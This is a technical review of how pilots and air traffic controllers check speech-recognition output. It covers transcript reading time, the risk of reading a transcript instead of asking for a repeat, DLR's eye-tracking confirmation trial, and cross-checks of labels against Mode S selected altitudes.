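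### Time spent looking down

A pilot who is reading a transcript is not looking out of the window or at the flight instruments. This matters most in small aircraft with one pilot, which most of these apps are designed for. On an airliner, one pilot can read while the other flies.

In the Cessna experiment, pilots looked at the tablet for an average of 147 seconds per flight (roughly 8% of a half-hour flight) with text alone and 127 seconds (roughly 7%) when they also heard the messages. Only 12% of this time fell within the first ten seconds after a message arrived. Lennertz and colleagues describe the other 88% as looking between messages, but some of it was probably spent reading and answering, since pilots often took about ten seconds to acknowledge a message. The rest suggests that a screen draws attention even when nothing new has arrived.

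A transcript of every radio call would change far more often than a display that receives 14 messages in half an hour. Showing only the calls for the pilot's own aircraft would give the pilot less to read, but it would leave out a call whenever the software missed the callsign.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how text affects pilots. *Investigating Pilot Performance Using Mixed-Modality Simulated Data Link* tested 16 pilots in a simulator. With text alone, they spent the most time looking down and were more likely to rate their workload as "high" or "dangerous". In an earlier experiment reviewed by Lennertz and colleagues, however, pilots flew more precisely and spotted other aircraft sooner when they had only text. Lennertz and colleagues think that improvements in synthetic speech between the two studies may explain the difference.

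None of these comparisons measures how much extra attention a transcript takes when it is added to an ordinary radio call. The Cessna pilots looked down less when speech accompanied the text, but none of their flights used speech alone. A pilot on the radio already hears the message, so a transcript can only add something to look at. It would save time only where it replaced another task, such as writing down a long clearance. Bajaj and Majumdar cite the view that pilots doing several things at once find speaking on the radio faster than reading text. If so, asking for a repeat may take less attention than finding the right line in a transcript.

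### Reading the screen instead of asking

Some makers of transcription tools present fewer repeats as a benefit. According to a copy of its marketing page, the iPad app FlightDouble produces transcripts precise enough that "you never have to ask for a repeat". Simulation pilots at DLR needed fewer repeats when they could read the controller's last few transmissions, which leaves more time for other calls on a busy frequency.

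Pilots will mostly need the text after a transmission they couldn't make out, and a recogniser is likely to find many of the same transmissions difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot can't make out one clearance in ten. The recogniser gets 98% of the clear ones right but only 70% of the unclear ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 95%

When the pilot depends on the transcript, it is wrong 30% of the time. If the pilot asks the controller to repeat the clearance, both the pilot and the recogniser get a second transmission to work from, which may be slower and less noisy.

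The controller may still catch a wrong altitude when the pilot reads it back. If *s* is the share of clearances that pilots read back from the screen because they did not understand the voice, *w* the share of those in which the text is wrong, and *h* the share of wrong readbacks that the controller catches, then

share of clearances left wrong = *s* × *w* × (1 − *h*)

With *s* = 10%, *w* = 30% and *h* = 50%, pilots would end up with a wrong clearance 1.5% of the time. If 1% of readbacks contain an error today and the controller misses half of them, 0.5% of clearances are left wrong. Even if transcripts prevented all of those errors, pilots reading from the screen instead of asking would introduce three times as many. To keep the total from rising, the text would have to be right for at least 90% of the transmissions that pilots could not make out.

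Pilots may also stop taking their own notes. In the Cessna experiment, they wrote down their clearance before take-off but none of the messages they received in flight, probably because the tablet kept a log. This is sensible with data link, because the log holds the actual clearances. With a transcript, a handwritten note would be a separate record of what the pilot heard. A pilot who follows Appareo's suggestion to stop writing clearances down can check the text only against memory.

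## Interfaces that prompt a check against the spoken word

Controllers and pilots can compare a recognised entry with the spoken words only while they remember them, so several designs try to prompt a check within seconds. In May 2021, DLR tested one that uses an eye tracker to detect whether the controller has looked at the entry. Only two controllers took part, and there were almost no errors for them to catch. Other designs rely on clicks, colours or the original recording, and one compares the label with the altitude the crew has selected on the autopilot.

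### Replacing a click with a look

In earlier DLR trials, controllers complained about having to click a check mark to confirm recognised values, because nearly all the values were right. The check mark also sat in a corner of the label, so clicking it drew their eyes away from the value they had to check. They preferred values to be accepted automatically, but a timer that does this also accepts values nobody has seen. *Integrating Eye- and Mouse-Tracking with Assistant Based Speech Recognition* (Ohneiser, Adamala and Salomea, 2021) describes a compromise in which the controller confirms a value by looking at its label.

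An infrared eye tracker at the bottom edge of the radar screen records reflections from the controller's pupil and cornea and calculates, 60 times a second, where on the screen the controller is looking. Software matches these points with the aircraft symbols, labels and waypoints displayed there. A look at a label counts only if the gaze rests on it for a minimum time, typically 200 to 300 milliseconds, which researchers call a fixation.

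The check then runs as follows:

1. The recognised value appears in yellow in the aircraft's label.
2. Until the tracker registers a fixation on that label, a frame around it changes colour every five seconds, from white to yellow, light blue and dark blue.
3. If the controller has not looked within 25 seconds of the value's appearance, the system discards the value.
4. If the controller does look, the frame turns green for a correction period of up to ten seconds. Values that the controller leaves alone then enter the system and turn white.

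The tracker becomes less accurate when the controller moves around, so resting the mouse pointer on the label also counts as a look.

In Vienna, the ten-second timer started when the value appeared, so a value that nobody saw took effect. In the eye-tracking design, an unseen value disappears, which can do more harm than good. At Vienna's accuracy, with 92.5% of commands right and 2.4% wrong, discarding unseen values would remove about 39 correct values for every wrong one, and each correct value removed would leave an outdated one in the label. Discarding unseen values makes more sense when a command is entered in the wrong aircraft's label, because the controller has no reason to look there and the old value is the correct one.

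### The trial with two controllers

Covid restrictions kept international controllers away, so DLR recruited two who lived nearby. One was an active tower and approach controller, and the other was a former trainee for the Düsseldorf approach. Each guided simulated arrivals to Düsseldorf in two runs of up to an hour, one with clicks and one with the eye tracker. The two controllers did the runs in opposite orders. The traffic scenario contained 38 aircraft. The simulator carried out the recognised commands without simulation pilots.

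In the middle 45 minutes of the eye-tracking runs, the controllers made an average of 123 transmissions containing 146 recognised commands. The tracker registered a look at the label after every transmission. The controllers usually looked while the frame was still in its first colour, so they rarely saw the later colours and could hardly judge them.

The controllers nevertheless found the work harder with the eye tracker. They rated their workload at 7 out of 10, compared with 4 when they clicked, and at 51 out of 100 on a second scale, compared with 35. Holding their gaze on a label felt somewhat physically demanding. When they gave many clearances in a short time, too many green frames appeared at once, and the frames seemed to need attention even when the controller had already looked. Clicking had also made them feel they had finished the check, whereas after a look the value stayed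 yellow until the correction time ran out. One controller wanted the check mark and cross back as an option.

Two people's ratings are too few to show that the design is harder to use in general. A faulty docking station also made the display lag by about a second. The lag affected both kinds of run, but it probably bothered the controllers more when they had to wait for a frame to respond to their eyes. Ohneiser concludes in the thesis that the method worked well technically and might replace clicking. The trial supports the first point but gives no evidence that controllers would find looking easier than clicking.

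### Looking is not comparing

The trial could not show whether looking at the output helps controllers catch errors, because a plausibility check removed almost all recognition errors before they reached the screen. The controllers could have confirmed every output without reading it.

The tracker is accurate to about a centimetre, which is enough to identify a label but not a field within it. If a controller looks at a label to read the aircraft's speed, the software also counts the new altitude as checked. Ohneiser considers the accuracy sufficient because labels seldom overlap. But information often overlapped on the Vienna display, according to the trial paper that Helmke and Ohneiser reprint, so the software could count a value as checked when the controller had looked at a neighbouring aircraft.

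Controllers also look at an aircraft for many reasons besides checking its label. In the same trial, Ohneiser and colleagues used gaze and mouse movements to predict which aircraft would receive the next clearance. For spoken clearances, the top prediction was correct 82.9% of the time, and the correct aircraft was among the top three more than 99.5% of the time. A controller who has just spoken to an aircraft is therefore probably still looking at it when the value appears, and may confirm the value without meaning to.

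Controllers also look at labels during routine scanning. The tracker recorded several thousand fixations per run, 42% of them on labels. If a controller made 3,000 fixations in 45 minutes and spread those on labels evenly over eight aircraft, each label would get a look about every 17 seconds, whether or not it showed a new value. Scanning alone would then confirm most values within the 25-second limit.

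If the controller has not looked at a transcribed value, that is better evidence that it went unchecked, and it justifies a prompt. But this evidence grows stronger with time, while the controller's memory of what was said fades. At Vienna's pace of one command every eight seconds, a controller who first looks after 20 seconds has already given two or three more commands.

When the recogniser misses a clearance, the eye tracker doesn't help, because no value appears and no frame prompts the controller to look. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues argue that research should focus on guiding attention to labels that may be wrong or incomplete, rather than on raising the recognition rate from 92.5% to 95%. They propose connecting speech recognition to other assistance systems that could identify such labels.

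Five Hungarian controllers tested attention prompts for events that software could identify, such as handovers and predicted conflicts. A rectangle appeared around the label, then a semi-transparent circle around the aircraft, and then a glow. The highlighting disappeared as soon as the controller looked. According to Ohneiser, the controllers reported less workload and better situation awareness than without the prompts. Those prompts marked events that needed attention, whereas most prompts for speech output would mark a correct value. Ohneiser and colleagues propose similar circles for speech output. The frame would disappear once the controller had looked, and controllers would get more time for corrections when there were more aircraft.

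### What each design asks of the user

| Design | What the user has to do | Errors it can expose | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | Click to accept each output | Wrong values, if the user reads before clicking | Trials with controllers and simulation pilots | Hundreds of clicks an hour |
| Automatic acceptance | Act on errors before the time limit | Wrong values that the user notices in time | Trials with Vienna approach controllers and with remote-tower controllers | No clicks, but unseen errors take effect |
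| Eye tracking | Look at the label | Values that nobody has looked at | Trial with two controllers, almost no errors shown | Frames on the screen, higher workload ratings |
| Colour for unconfirmed values | Notice the colour and read the value | Wrong values while the colour lasts | Part of several trials, without a comparison | More colour on a busy screen |
| Every filled field visible | Read the whole label | Wrong and missing values in those fields | Indirect, from the hidden line in Vienna | Larger labels |
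| Nothing shown at low confidence | Search or type by hand | None, but it prevents some wrong outputs | Strict callsign rule in Madrid, two controllers | More missing outputs |
| Audio replay | Listen again | Wrong words, once the user is suspicious | On sale to pilots | A few seconds each time |
| Comparison with the selected altitude | Resolve mismatches | Wrong and missing levels | In operation, but only a proposal for pre-filled labels | Nuisance alerts and extra radio calls |

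Explicit confirmation is more of a burden for controllers than for the simulation pilots whom Helmke and colleagues studied, because controllers also have to keep aircraft apart. The Vienna controllers gave 456 label commands an hour. If each transmission contained about 1.2 commands, as in the eye-tracking runs, and required one click, they would click about 380 times an hour, or once every nine or ten seconds. The great majority of the values would be correct, so controllers might well start clicking without reading them.

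The burden also depends on the input device. In the Düsseldorf trials, controllers confirmed and corrected values either with a mouse or by tapping and swiping on a touch screen. Ohneiser reports that they rated their workload slightly lower with the mouse, at 74.2 compared with 78.5 for touch and 87.0 for fully manual entry. But with touch they needed 15% less time for a secondary task, and the labels had 7.5% fewer mismatches with the correct entries.

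Colour requires no clicks, and the Vienna and eye-tracking trials both used it for values that had not yet taken effect. Neither trial included pre-filled labels without the colour, so its effect on how well controllers catch errors is unknown. In Vienna, the colour lasted only ten seconds. Designers could leave a faint mark on values that took effect without a click, so that a controller could find them later, but most labels would soon have one.

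Hiding fields saves space, but controllers overlook gaps in them, as they did in Vienna with a line that appeared only under the mouse pointer. DLR's 2021 display showed approach clearances and handovers in the label's third line, which was always visible. An eye tracker would make hidden fields riskier, because the system would count a look at the label as a check of the hidden line too.

A system that shows nothing when its confidence is low leaves more gaps, but the Madrid system made some of them visible. When it could not identify the callsign in a controller's transmission, its command window displayed the code NO_IND and kept the transcript available. A controller who reads that window is more likely to notice the gap than one who sees only an unchanged label.

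### Listening to the clearance again

A replay lets the user check a doubtful entry against the spoken words. The recording does not depend on any of the software, whereas the transcript comes from the same recogniser as the entry.

Listeners who replay a transmission may still hear what they expect to hear, and a noisy pilot transmission is just as noisy the second time. Users also need a reason to replay the audio, so a controller who has not noticed that an entry is missing will not replay the clearance.

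Replaying a transmission takes about as long as the original. In Vienna's heavy traffic, controllers and simulation pilots occupied the frequency 70% of the time, according to Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues, so a controller would often have to follow a recording and a live call at once. Designers could shorten the replay by linking each value in the label to the moment the controller spoke it. Even then, replay would suit occasional doubts better than routine checks.

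Appareo's Stratus Insight app gives pilots a replay control below the text. The controller trials discussed so far did not measure how often people would use such a control or which errors they would catch with it.

### Comparing the label with the crew's selected altitude

Many aircraft carry a Mode S transponder that transmits the selected altitude, which SKYbrary's *Mode S* defines as the level that the pilot enters by hand. Software can compare this with the level in the label. The pilot selects the level after hearing the controller on the radio, so the selection doesn't depend on the recogniser, and a wrong level in the label shows up as a mismatch. The comparison also works when the recogniser misses a clearance. For example, the crew may select 200 while the label still shows 240. Clicks, colours and eye tracking can't reveal a missed clearance, because they need a new value on the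 screen.

In a hypothetical example, the recogniser gets 2% of levels wrong and crews select the wrong level after 1% of clearances. If these failures are independent, both happen in 0.02% of cases, or one in 5,000, and the comparison fails only if both produce the same wrong level. The true figure may be higher because an unclear word from the controller could mislead both the crew and the recogniser. Rereading the transcript doesn't give the same protection, because a wrong word in the transcript leads directly to the wrong level in the label.

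| What happens | Label | Crew selects | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller says 200 and the recogniser returns 210 | 210 | 200 | Yes |
| The controller says 200 and the recogniser returns nothing | 240 | 200 | Yes |
| The controller says 200 and the crew sets 210 | 200 | 210 | Yes |
| The controller means 210, says 200 and types the entry | 210 | 200 | Yes |
| The controller means 210 and says 200, and the system fills in the label | 200 | 200 | No |
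| The controller says 200 and the crew deliberately sets an intermediate level first | 200 | 220 | Yes, without an error |

When controllers type their own label entries, comparing the label with the crew's response can catch a slip of the tongue, because controllers usually type what they meant to say. Pre-filling the label from the transcript removes this benefit, because the label and the crew's response then both reflect what the controller actually said.

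The same applies to a clearance for the wrong aircraft. *Mode S* (Edmunds, 2010) describes a controller who meant to clear one aircraft to climb to level 170 but used another's similar callsign. The controller saw the second aircraft's selected level change to 170, recognised the mistake and kept the aircraft safely apart. With pre-filling, that aircraft's label would also have shown 170, so an automatic comparison would have raised no alert and the controller would still have had to notice the unexpected change. Displaying the selected level could therefore help when a wrong highlight has led a controller to address the wrong aircraft, but an automatic comparison would not.

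The British air traffic control provider NATS has displayed selected altitudes to controllers at London Terminal Control since December 2005. The controllers compared them with the cleared levels by eye. NATS expected this to prevent some level busts, in which an aircraft fails to keep to its cleared level, for example because the crew reads back the right level but sets another. Edmunds reports that the risk from the causes NATS had singled out, measured by the severity of the resulting level busts, fell by 63%. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, NATS was also running an awareness campaign about level busts, and Edmunds acknowledges that other factors influenced the result.

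The NATS figure concerns mistakes by crews and controllers, not recognition errors. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues propose the comparison for pre-filled labels but did not test it. It would cover only some of the errors left in Vienna, where 34 of the 198 wrong or missing entries were altitudes. The transponder also transmits actual heading and airspeed, but software could compare these with the label only after the aircraft had turned or changed speed.

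The software would have to give the crew time to select the new level, because the recogniser may fill in the label while the pilot is still reading back the clearance. Some mismatches are also deliberate. On published routes with altitude restrictions, crews may select a different level from the one in their clearance, and on final approach they may set the altitude for a missed approach in advance. NATS therefore removes the selected altitude from the label during final approach.

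In its 2019 position paper *Downlink of pilot selected levels*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA complains that such alerts lead to unnecessary radio calls and have even caused discussions on the frequency. Because label errors are rare, deliberate selections could easily cause most of the alerts. IFALPA still wants to keep them as a safety net but insists that the selected level must not replace the pilot's readback.

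Even when the selected level matches the label, the aircraft may not stop there. Edmunds mentions 35 cases in which the autopilot failed to capture the selected altitude. A second alert can catch these cases by comparing the label with the aircraft's actual level. It also works for aircraft that do not transmit a selected altitude. However, it normally appears only after the aircraft has left or passed its cleared level, according to *Cleared Level Adherence Monitoring (CLAM)*, a SKYbrary article. A deviation of 300 to 400 feet is often enough to lose separation from another aircraft. This alert also depends on the label being updated promptly and correctly, so if the speech recogniser misses a clearance, the alert can go off when the crew has done nothing wrong.

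With either alert, a controller who trusts the label may repeat a recognition error to the crew as a clearance. If the alert came with a replay of the last clearance to that aircraft, the controller could listen to it for a few seconds before calling the crew. If the crew had selected the right level, the controller could then correct the label without a radio call.
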